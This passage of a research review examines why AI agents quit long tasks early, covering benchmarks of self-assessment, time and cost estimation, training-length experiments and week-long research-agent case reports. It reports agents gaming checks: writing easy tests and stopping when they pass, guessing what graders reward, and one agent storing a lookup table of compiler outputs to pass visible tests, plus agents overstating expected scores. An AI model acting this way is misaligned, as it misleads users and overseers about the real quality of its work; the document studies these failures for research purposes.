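These results show that o1 and o3-mini, when allowed to stop, did so before reaching the limit of their ability, but they don't show why the models stopped. An agent might stop because it wrongly believes it has finished, because it won't persist, or because it learned a habit of short runs in training. In all three cases, it would have to keep working if the harness gave it no way to stop. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained either model to decide when a task is over.

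Developers replaced all three models long ago, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current agents. A repeat with newer models would be more informative if it changed the prompts and the option to stop separately. Giving agents accurate odds of success or a trusted verdict on their work would help to show why they stop, but none of the experiments described here did so.

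## Whether agents can judge their own progress, quality and time

An agent deciding whether to stop has to judge which of its versions is best, how good that version is, how much work remains, and how much time has passed and is still needed. It can be good at one of these and bad at another. An agent may correctly choose its second aircraft design over its first, yet expect a score of 70 from a design that earns 45. It may know that a program lacks three features but not whether they will take ten minutes or two hours. Agents are much better at comparing versions than at the other three judgments.

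### Choosing between versions

Agents on OWE-Bench lose little by choosing for themselves which version to submit. Cole and colleagues found that in runs with at least two different submissions, the last one, which is the only one that counts, scored on average 1.7 points below the run's best. Choosing the submission with the highest score on the example cases would have raised the score by less than a point.

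Scores on the example cases also help choose between separate runs. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score those cases, they compared three ways of picking one of each model's eight attempts.

| Rule for picking one of eight attempts | Average hidden score |
| --- | --- |
| Pick at random | 25.8 |
| Pick the highest score on the example cases | 32.2 |
| Pick the highest hidden score, in hindsight | 38.0 |

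The example cases captured about half of the gain available in hindsight. The models' own forecasts of their hidden scores captured 41%.

Comparing versions is easier than scoring them because a shared error cancels out. An agent that overrates all its versions by 20 points still picks the best one. But the errors aren't always shared. On tasks where the example cases overstated the hidden score more, they helped less in choosing between attempts.

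This skill helps an agent that has worked too long, because the agent can go back to an earlier version. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, because that requires comparing the current version with one that doesn't exist yet.

### Estimating how good the work is

After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the run's log, and asked it to forecast the hidden score and give an interval that should contain the true score 80% of the time. In the prompt, they pointed out the difference between example and hidden cases and asked for the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious, if anything.

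The forecasts were still 21 points too high on average (95% interval 18 to 25). The true score fell within the forecast interval in 55% of runs and below it in 44%, so nearly all the misses were overestimates. If the only problem were that the intervals were too narrow, the true score would have fallen above them about as often as below.

The 21 points combine two errors. The models expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the example cases, but they actually scored about 18 points lower. Underestimating that drop accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points, and the other 9 must come from overrating their work on the example cases.

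A forecast made from a finished log may differ from what the agent believed when it stopped, but 89% of the logs contain an estimate the agent made during the run. Those estimates were 25 points too high, so the agents were already overconfident while they could still have continued. Agents that had measured their score on the example cases overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points, close to the actual drop of 20.4 points on those tasks. They seem to have assumed that most of the measured score would carry over.

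In about half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its work would fail on new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

Overconfidence of this size can shorten a run, but mainly when the choice between stopping and continuing is close. Suppose an agent's work would score 42 out of 100, the agent believes it would score 63, and another hour would close a fifth of the remaining distance to 100. The hour would add 11.6 points, but the agent expects 7.4. If an hour must add at least 10 points to be worthwhile, the agent wrongly stops, but if 3 points are enough, it continues despite its mistake. This error can't easily explain why an agent would stop after a tenth of its time when using the rest has almost no downside.

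### More checking against the same cases

If careless checking caused the overconfidence, an instruction to check more should reduce it. Cole and colleagues tested this by giving each of the 192 finished submissions to two new runs, each with one more hour to improve it. One run received a neutral instruction to improve the work. The other was also told to measure the current submission, compare each change with it, set aside some example cases where feasible, and resubmit the original if no change proved better.

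| What happened in the extra hour | Neutral instruction | Instruction to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent resubmitted the original unchanged | 3% | 18% |
| The submission improved | 54% | 35% |
| The submission got worse | 25% | 23% |

The agents checked more, running the scoring tool 6.6 times per run instead of 5.4, and kept the original far more often. Yet the average scores differed by only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7. The extra caution prevented Opus 5.5's loss on the code-arrangement task but reduced the gains elsewhere.

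Checking helped so little because scores on the example cases rarely fell when a submission got worse. Across both instructions, 92 runs ended with a worse submission than they started with. In 80 of them, the score on the example cases had held steady or risen, so an agent that checked only those cases had no sign that it had made its submission worse.

Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from missing evidence. But the agents knew that the grader would use other cases, and they could have lowered their forecasts to allow for that. Subtracting 21 points from every forecast would have removed the average error without any extra tests. The experiment covered only two models and two tasks. Agents that can write realistic new test cases might gain more from checking.

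### Estimating the work that remains

*BAGEN* tests whether a model can tell, partway through a run, how much more budget it will need. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the model that had produced it, stopping after every turn except the last. At each stop, the model saw how much it had used so far and gave a lower and an upper bound for how much more it would need, or answered "impossible" if it judged that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, they could not use up its budget or change what the model did.

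The benchmark covers five models and four kinds of task. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has a budget of 2,500 tokens, and search questions have 3,500. Software repairs can take up to 160 turns, and a simulated warehouse business has limits on time, storage and spending.

When a run succeeded, the interval earned a score for being both correct and narrow. If *R* is the true remaining cost and the model's bounds are *L* and *U*, then

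score = 1 − (U − L)/R, if *R* lies between *L* and *U*

with a minimum of 0. An interval that misses *R* scores 0, as does a wrong answer of "impossible". If a run needed another 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8. An estimate of 500 to 1,500 would score 0 because it is too wide to be useful, and so would 1,100 to 1,200, because it misses.

The models did poorly on this test. The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, where its intervals contained the true cost 50% of the time. On software repairs, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 44.3%. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. Success at the task correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35.

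This optimism is also why the models recognised failing runs so late. *BAGEN* probably overstates the delay somewhat, because it counts "feasible" as wrong whenever the recorded run failed, even though a different continuation from the same point might have succeeded.

Even a late warning can save tokens. A harness that ended each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but the overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

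The opposite mistake, judging a solvable task impossible, is more relevant to early quitting. In runs that went on to succeed, the models answered "impossible" at only 2.2% to 6.6% of the points where the researchers asked. The result may not hold for a day-long project, since most of the *BAGEN* runs lasted a few dozen turns at most and some only two.

A model can learn to make better estimates, but the skill doesn't transfer well. Small models trained on one task and tested on another scored only 17% to 36% as high as they had on the first.

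### Estimating time

A language model has no internal clock. An agent can run a command that shows the time or read the timestamps in its logs, but otherwise it has to infer time from text. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested how well models estimate task duration, using 68 tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. Before starting, GPT-5 typically predicted that a task would take 6.1 times as long as it did, and GPT-4o 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no reliable relation to the actual times.

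Garikaparthi's explanation is that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed. That speed depends on the hardware and how busy the service is, and the prompt doesn't include either detail.

The models could easily tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, but they did worse when the task that looked harder took less time. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of 11 such pairs, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty.

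Even after finishing a task, the models couldn't reliably estimate how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that took 8, but on longer tasks with tools it estimated 30 seconds for work that took ten minutes. An agent without a clock could therefore stop early because it overestimates the time it has used, or run over because it underestimates it.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked similar questions of newer agents working with their usual tools, on tasks ranging from short questions to long research projects. The agents mostly overestimated how long they would take. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, a mistake known as the planning fallacy.

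The agents estimated elapsed time much more accurately when the record of their run contained clues such as timestamps. Removing these clues multiplied the typical error by about five for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from short questions where the agent had stretched its work to fill a requested time. The agents seem to rely on their logs to tell how much time has passed, so a visible clock should fix most errors about time already spent.

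Even with a clock, an agent has to estimate how long its next step will take. If it expects a ten-minute experiment to take an hour, it will stop with 50 minutes left. Such overestimates could explain some of Opus 5.5's stops on OWE-Bench. In one run, it decided with about 23 minutes left that it had no time for another change and a full check. But the forecasts in both timing studies were for whole tasks. An agent's forecast of its next step could be more accurate, especially if it has just timed a similar step.

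Early quitting could make an agent's time forecast look too long. If an agent expects 90 minutes of work and stops after 30, it may have misjudged the task or left most of it undone. Garikaparthi's results suggest that misjudgment is at least part of the explanation, because the forecast errors were large even when the agent completed the task.

### Why cost forecasts are too low and time forecasts too high

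These results seem to conflict because the models in *BAGEN* expected to need less than they did, while the agents in the timing studies expected to need more.

| Study | What the model estimated | Tasks | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garikaparthi | Time for the whole task | Replies of 1 to 90 seconds | Too high for the GPT models |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Time for the whole task | Short questions to long projects | Too high |
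| *BAGEN* | Remaining tokens, or money, storage and simulated weeks | Runs averaging 2 to 63 turns | Too low |

Task length can't fully explain why the errors went in opposite directions, because Garikaparthi's tasks and many of *BAGEN*'s were short. *BAGEN* collects estimates of the remaining cost partway through a run, but that can't fully explain the difference either. In a pilot, its researchers asked for the total cost before the first action, and those estimates were usually too low as well.

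The unit of measurement is a more likely reason. If the model spends most of a run generating text, the run time is roughly the number of tokens divided by the model's speed. The error in a time forecast then has two parts:

forecast time / actual time = (forecast tokens / actual tokens) × (actual speed / assumed speed)

Suppose a run needs 30,000 tokens and the model predicts 20,000. The model generates 60 tokens a second, but its time forecast assumes a slower, more human pace of 10. It will forecast 33 minutes for a run that takes about 8, so the forecast is four times the actual time even though the model underestimated the work by a third.

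Part of the difference may also come from whether the model is given a limit. *BAGEN* shows the model its budget, which could lower its estimates, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' time limits. Asking one agent to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same runs would show how much of the difference comes from the unit of measurement.

### Acting on a judgment

An accurate judgment helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhang and colleagues, whose models kept using a search tool after calling its results useless, also tested what the decision to stop depends on. They compared decisions at the same step of a run, with the latest result useless in both cases. In one case, the agent had judged every earlier result useless too. In the other, it had judged at least one earlier result useful. The measure is

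Δ = P(answers now | all results useless) − P(answers now | an earlier result useful)

Δ should be positive for an agent that stops using the tool as bad results accumulate, and zero for one that stops after a set number of steps. The table shows Δ for four open models under five conditions.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added instruction | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
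| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, plus the budget and a step counter | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, plus a rule to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Harness enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A negative value doesn't necessarily mean the agent is behaving irrationally, because an agent that has already found something useful has good reason to answer. But in a separate analysis that accounted for this, additional useless results still did not make the three smaller models more likely to stop. Showing those models a running count of useless results didn't change this.

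Some of the added instructions made agents stop sooner, but not at better moments. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often gave up on a tool that was about to recover. When the tool would work only after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Telling the three smaller models their budget made them wait until their last action to answer. When the budget was doubled, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and succeeded no more often.

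The same model can stop too late in one setting and too early in another. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode made it stop earlier, whether or not the evidence justified stopping. When the search tool failed throughout, the model answered from memory on 11% of questions with reasoning off and 97% with it on. Answering from memory is usually the better choice when the tool is broken. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

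With the enforced rule, after five useless results in a row, the harness instead leaves the agent no action except answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, improved from 63.2% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error.

The main results held on 300 new questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before those runs but didn't register them independently. The tool failures were artificial, and a rule that suits tools that recover within three failures could make an agent give up too soon on tools that take longer.

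### How much early quitting this could explain

Overconfidence about finished work should make agents stop early. On OWE-Bench, this overconfidence was common and appeared before the runs ended. It is consistent with the run in which Opus 5.5 stopped an hour early because it saw little left to gain, and with the terminal runs that ended close to completion.

But across models, overconfidence isn't consistently related to time used. Gemini 4 Argon overestimated its hidden scores the most, by 40 points, and used 78% of its time. Beam 1.0 overestimated them the least, by 13 points, and used 32%. The models also differ in ability, so overconfidence could still affect how much time any one of them uses.

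Beam scored 3.3 out of 100 on average, so even with an error of 13 points, it must have forecast a score below 20. It still stopped with about two-thirds of its time unused. It can't have judged the work close to the best possible, although it may not have found a way to improve it. In week-long research projects, some agents have stopped after their own reviewer rejected the work.

A model that stops early on some requests can run over on others. At the shortest working time Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested for each task, Fable 5.1 ran over in 79% of runs, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. At the longest, it usually stopped well short. A constant tendency to declare work finished too soon would not produce both results, but an agent could produce them by working until the task seems done, regardless of the requested time.

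One of the rival explanations described earlier, that agents misjudge what another hour would bring, remains plausible for many early stops. To test it, researchers could ask a copy of the agent during the run what the next hour would add, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results, and then make the original agent continue for that hour. Cole and colleagues have released their runs, so others could already do the simpler test proposed earlier, which compares agents' self-ratings with when they stopped.

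## Stopping when the visible tests pass, and what training rewards

An agent that writes its own tests also chooses how hard they are, so a pass may be poor evidence that its work is right. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. If the list has an even number of items, the function must average the two middle ones, and if the list is empty, it must return `None`. The agent writes this:

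```
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

It then writes two tests, runs them and ends the run when both pass.

| Input | Required result | Actual result | Did the agent test it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | No |
| [ ] | None | Error | No |

Both tests are correct, and the agent can truthfully report that they passed. But the function fails in both special cases the user named.

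Passing these easy tests is weak evidence that the code is right. Suppose the code has a 50% chance of being fully right before the agent tests it, and that correct code always passes. If flawed code passes the easy tests 95% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51%. If flawed code passes harder tests 20% of the time, passing those instead would raise it to 83%. An agent that treats both results as equally strong evidence will stop too early after passing the easy tests.

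### Agents that guess how they will be graded

Fu, the practitioner who described this behavior, saw it in the agents' written reasoning, where they guessed which tests the evaluation would run. The agents didn't rewrite tests to always pass, hard-code the expected answers or tamper with the scoring, so a monitor looking for cheating would find nothing. Fu saw the same pattern in general office work, where the agent guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met those expectations.

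Fu proposes that the cause is reward seeking, a term from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. It means that a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. A model can do this without exploiting any loophole. Fu also cites a Google DeepMind experiment called MONA, in which an agent had to write a test and then code to pass it. The agent learned to test only that an empty list gives an empty list, and then to write a function that always returns an empty list. This suggests that training can produce first-pass stopping, at least when the agent writes its own test.

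Fu also cites evidence that fits the explanation less well. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability made a model more likely to write that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Coding tasks are more like capability tests, though a model could suspect an evaluation without writing it down.

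This is still one practitioner's report, with no model names or count of affected runs. Fu also says that the cause is still unclear and that the problem tends to get worse as models get larger. An agent might write easy tests simply because those are the first it comes up with. One check would be to tell some agents that the grader is thorough, without adding any requirement. If the agents are catering to a grader they imagine as shallow, this should make them test more widely.

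### What visible tests miss

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a pass on visible tests can mislead. They set coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set, with an average of 93 tests, checks whether the features work together. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test needs both in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. The measure is

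gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap also grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks that need under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks that need over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

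Agents rarely cheated deliberately. One that did had been asked to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, agents built parts that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

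A follow-up by Zhao and colleagues suggests that part of the gap is lack of ability, although they call all of it reward hacking. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could do that work but had stopped early because no visible test was failing. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, so those agents probably couldn't make the features work together even when they saw the failures.

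An outer program kept prompting the agent to refine its code, so the benchmark doesn't measure when an agent would stop, but it is a useful test of forced loops, one of the remedies that Fu found helpful. More rounds of work did not reliably shrink the gap, and in some settings widened it. In the compiler case, the same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the outer program selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A loop that keeps an agent working can therefore make the result worse if the only feedback comes from tests the agent already passes. Cole and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their extra-hour runs, where scores on the example cases rarely fell when a submission got worse.

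### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Even good hidden tests cover only part of what a user wants. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to implement each request fully, without seeing the tests, which came from the developers' original solutions. It passed them in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

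METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't fully implement its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, and 42 minutes to fix a typical pull request among the 15. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most.

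METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger follow-up, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests by five models. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so METR scaled the models' results to that figure. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The average merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

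Many of the rejections were for style, but some of the changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Maintainers in the follow-up ignored missing tests, a fault that all four passing changes had in 2025, so the follow-up was lenient in that respect. The newest model the follow-up covered was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Neither comparison recorded how much budget the agents had left, so we can't tell whether more time would have fixed these faults. An agent may also leave out documentation because it doesn't know the project's rules. METR points out that the agents had one attempt with no feedback, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. But the results show how much work would go unrewarded if training counted only tests.

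### How a reward treats work that no test checks

Work that the grader doesn't check adds nothing to a reward based only on tests. If the reward also includes a length penalty, that work lowers it. *SUMONE* (2026) has a simple formula of this kind. It trains a model to summarise an agent's history, and the penalty keeps the summaries from growing too long:

R(S) = Q(S) − λ|S|/L_max

Q(S) measures how well the original history can be reconstructed from the summary S. |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

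This formula scores a text, but a developer could score an agent's run the same way, with Q as the share of the grader's tests that pass and the length as the number of turns. Suppose the agent writing the median function may use up to 100 turns. After 10 turns its function handles the two easy cases, and with 10 more it would handle all four. The table uses a small penalty of λ = 0.1.

| What the grader tests | Length penalty | Reward for stopping at 10 turns | Reward for continuing to 20 |
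| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two easy cases | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two easy cases | λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All four cases | λ = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With a shallow grader and no length penalty, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it does the extra work, so even a tiny penalty makes stopping the better choice. A difference of 0.01 can matter because *SUMONE* uses GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. When every attempt passes, their rewards differ only because of length. With a thorough grader, the same penalty is far too small to make stopping the better choice. A length penalty is therefore much more likely to cause first-pass stopping when the training tests are easy.

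A cap on run length has a different effect. In the setup that *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes, a run that reaches the cap without completing the task earns 0, but steps before the cap cost nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the work is right if the agent submits now, *p′* the chance after more work, and *q* the chance of finishing that work before the cap. Continuing earns more on average if

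q × p′ > p

If more work would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent should continue only if *q*, its chance of finishing in time, is at least 57%. Continuing is nearly always better far from the cap, where *q* is close to 1, but near the cap it is better to submit doubtful work than to risk a zero. A cap alone would therefore train an agent to leave a margin before its deadline, as Opus 5.5 does on OWE-Bench. It could also lead the agent to stop too early on longer tasks, if the agent learns roughly how many steps a run lasts and applies that number to them.

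Developers have good reasons to start with short runs. *h1* (2025) gives the mathematics for rewards that depend only on the final outcome. If every step of a task must be right and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a fifty-step task 0.5% of the time. A model that attempts only fifty-step tasks would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The remedy is to train on short tasks first and lengthen them as the model improves. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent, gradually raises the cap to 75 turns because, early in training, the agent often lost direction in long attempts and then took a long series of poor actions.

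Some developers also try to keep length limits from discouraging long answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training coding models to write long answers. Under certain conditions, the method excludes answers that hit the length limit from the training update, so being cut off doesn't count against them. Published work therefore includes both rewards that could teach models to stop early and methods that counteract this. That work mostly uses small or open models, so it can't show what the developers of the leading agents do.

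### A model trained for long sessions

If short episodes teach agents to stop early, training on long ones should make them stop later. The best-known model that may have been trained this way is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's first model trained to work across several context windows. When one window is nearly full, the harness condenses the history and the model continues in a new window, a process called compaction. OpenAI says the model has worked on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

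The announcement doesn't say how often runs last that long or how long the previous model worked on the same tasks. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at medium effort ran longer than the other GPT coding models but still left more than half of its time unused.

A comparison with the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex can't isolate the effect of long training because too much else changed. OpenAI built the new model on an updated reasoning model and added new kinds of training task. The published benchmark scores also compare the two models at different effort settings. Compaction itself lengthens runs, since a run that would have ended when the context window filled can now continue, even if the model is no less inclined to stop. The new model also used 30% fewer thinking tokens than its predecessor at medium effort on SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI had made it think less on ordinary tasks while preparing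 it for longer ones.

### The same model trained on short and long episodes

Two experiments avoid these problems by training copies of one small model on episodes of different lengths. *Thinking vs. Doing*, whose "continue" prompts improved web agents without training, also trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, with reinforcement learning. It capped training episodes at 5, 10 or 20 steps and tested the copies with a limit of 30. The copy trained with a 5-step cap often stopped prematurely, even though it had many steps left.

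This may be because training kept only the successful runs and made the actions in them more likely. With a cap of 5 steps, the model learned only from runs that ended by the fifth step. If a model solves some tasks in three steps and others in twelve, it would learn only from the three-step solutions under this cap.

A larger version of the experiment tested the agents on real websites.

| Training | Tasks completed |
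| --- | --- |
| None | 55.8% |
| Cap of 10 steps | 59.1% |
| Cap of 30 steps | 45.2% |
| Cap raised from 10 to 30 during training | 64.8% |

With a fixed cap of 10 steps, the agent used fewer steps as training went on. With a fixed cap of 30 steps, its runs grew longer, but it drifted into aimless browsing and did worse than with no training. When the researchers raised the cap gradually, runs first got shorter and then longer again. This is strong evidence that episode length in training affects when an agent stops, but stopping later improved results only when the agent had first learned to use its steps well.

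Longer episodes did not eliminate early stopping either. The best agent was asked for a code repository from 2022 but found one from 2021, correctly noted that the repository didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. This looks more like a lack of persistence than false confidence.

The other experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 command-line runs by a stronger model, but cut each run off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, depending on the copy. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

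| Training runs cut at | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 61 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues report that the shortest cut, 4,000 tokens, caused agents to stop too early and the longest caused them to persist too long. The shortest cut may have worked much like the cap in the web experiment. The copy never saw the end of a run longer than 4,000 tokens, so every ending it learned from came early. The evidence for excess persistence is that successful runs averaged 12.7 turns with the longest cut and 10.8 with the 12,000-token cut, for about the same number of successes. Successful runs don't show the early stopping, however, because they were shortest on average with the 12,000-token cut.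 If the 4,000-token copy did quit early, it must have done so mainly in runs that failed.

Choosing the long examples carefully helped more than using all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on runs cut at 8,000 tokens. They then continued training with runs of up to 16,000 tokens, using only the three-quarters of long runs whose later parts that copy predicted best. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126.

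In both experiments, the agents trained on shorter episodes also had less to learn from. The web agent with a cap of 5 had fewer and shorter successful runs, and the terminal agent with the shortest cut trained on far fewer tokens. Some of their early stops may therefore have come from weaker skills, not from a learned habit of short runs. A longer cap also affected learning speed differently across experiments. It slowed learning in the web experiment, but *DigiRL* (2024), which trained agents to operate a phone, found that they learned faster with a cap of 20 steps than with a cap of 10.

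In a decisive test, researchers would train some copies of one strong model on short episodes and others on long ones, with the same amount of successful work to learn from. They would then give every copy the same open-ended tasks and many hours to work on them. Whenever a copy stopped, they would save its work and make it continue, to see whether it had stopped too early.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on a large model or on tasks that last hours, probably in part because of the cost. Training the four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model took Dang and colleagues about 118 hours on four H100 processors, and leading models are far larger. The developers of leading models could most easily run a smaller version of the test, since they already train many intermediate versions of their models and control the episode lengths.

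## Case reports from week-long AI research projects

Training experiments haven't yet covered tasks that last for days, but researchers have kept detailed logs of a few agents working that long. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online.

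The goal of one project, Personas, was to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The goal of the other, TabPFN, was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate because the incoming data have changed.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for graphics processors, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any time, and the logs show that they often did. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) summary of the study, reports that the team encouraged the agents to spend their budgets. Each agent could send its paper to three outside AI review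 tools and to its own reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and wrote full papers. The original authors found a few minor results interesting but rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early exploration | Ended after 5 hours, with 36–48 planned | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
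| When the agent first stopped | Rated its own paper below "Weak Accept" | 3.5 hours left, own reviewer at "Weak Reject" |
| Result of the 24-hour extension | A nine-hour experiment that failed | A new draft, again a "Weak Reject" |
| Model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Original authors' score (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The researchers granted the extension because both agents had submitted drafts that fell short of their own reviewer's standard, along with a list of what they would do with more time. The Personas agent spent its extra day testing a new method on three A100 processors. When the method failed decisively, the agent recorded the negative result and stopped. The TabPFN agent submitted its final draft with two hours left.

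### How much the agents left unused

One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had again rejected the paper. But seven hours was only about 5% of its allotted time, and the TabPFN agent first stopped with 3% of its original time left. Both agents came much closer to their time limits than most agents on PostTrainBench did.

They left much more of their money unspent, but this is weak evidence of early quitting because stopping early wasn't the main reason for it. The TabPFN agent spent about 40% of its model budget over roughly 142 hours. At that rate, another seven hours would have used only another 2% of the budget. To spend it all, the agent would have had to work differently throughout, for example by having several subagents (helper agents it could start) pursue different approaches at once.

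The researchers' trial runs are a clearer example of stopping early. Opus 4.8, with its reasoning mode off, returned papers on the same two questions within a few days instead of working close to the deadline. The researchers thought these papers were too poor to send to the original authors. For the main runs, they set reasoning to extra-high, but they also revised the harness and told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, so the higher reasoning setting may not be the only reason the main runs lasted longer.

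### What the agents knew when they stopped

These runs are useful for comparing the proposed causes because the agents had information that many benchmark agents lack. They could see their remaining budgets, had been encouraged to use them, and had received a negative verdict on their work. They reported that verdict instead of claiming that their papers were good enough, so this wasn't ordinary false completion.

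Under the simplified predictions given earlier, only an agent that lacks goal persistence should stop despite a trusted "not done" verdict. Stopping after a rejection therefore seems to indicate a lack of persistence.

But the agents received conflicting reviews. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision across the two projects, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Their own reviewer was also too lenient, usually giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. The agents may have overestimated how close they were to an acceptable paper.

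Repeated rejections can also make stopping more reasonable. The TabPFN agent revised its paper through ten rounds of review, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". An agent learns from the first rejection that its paper has faults to fix, but by the tenth it also has evidence that its fixes aren't working, so it may reasonably expect little from an eleventh round.

The extension also suggests that the agents didn't stop simply because they lacked persistence. Both had listed further steps before they stopped, and both resumed work when they got another day. The Personas agent's experiment took nine hours, so it wouldn't have fitted into seven. An agent with an idea that size could reasonably decide it had too little time left to try it, though it could still have used the time to improve the paper.

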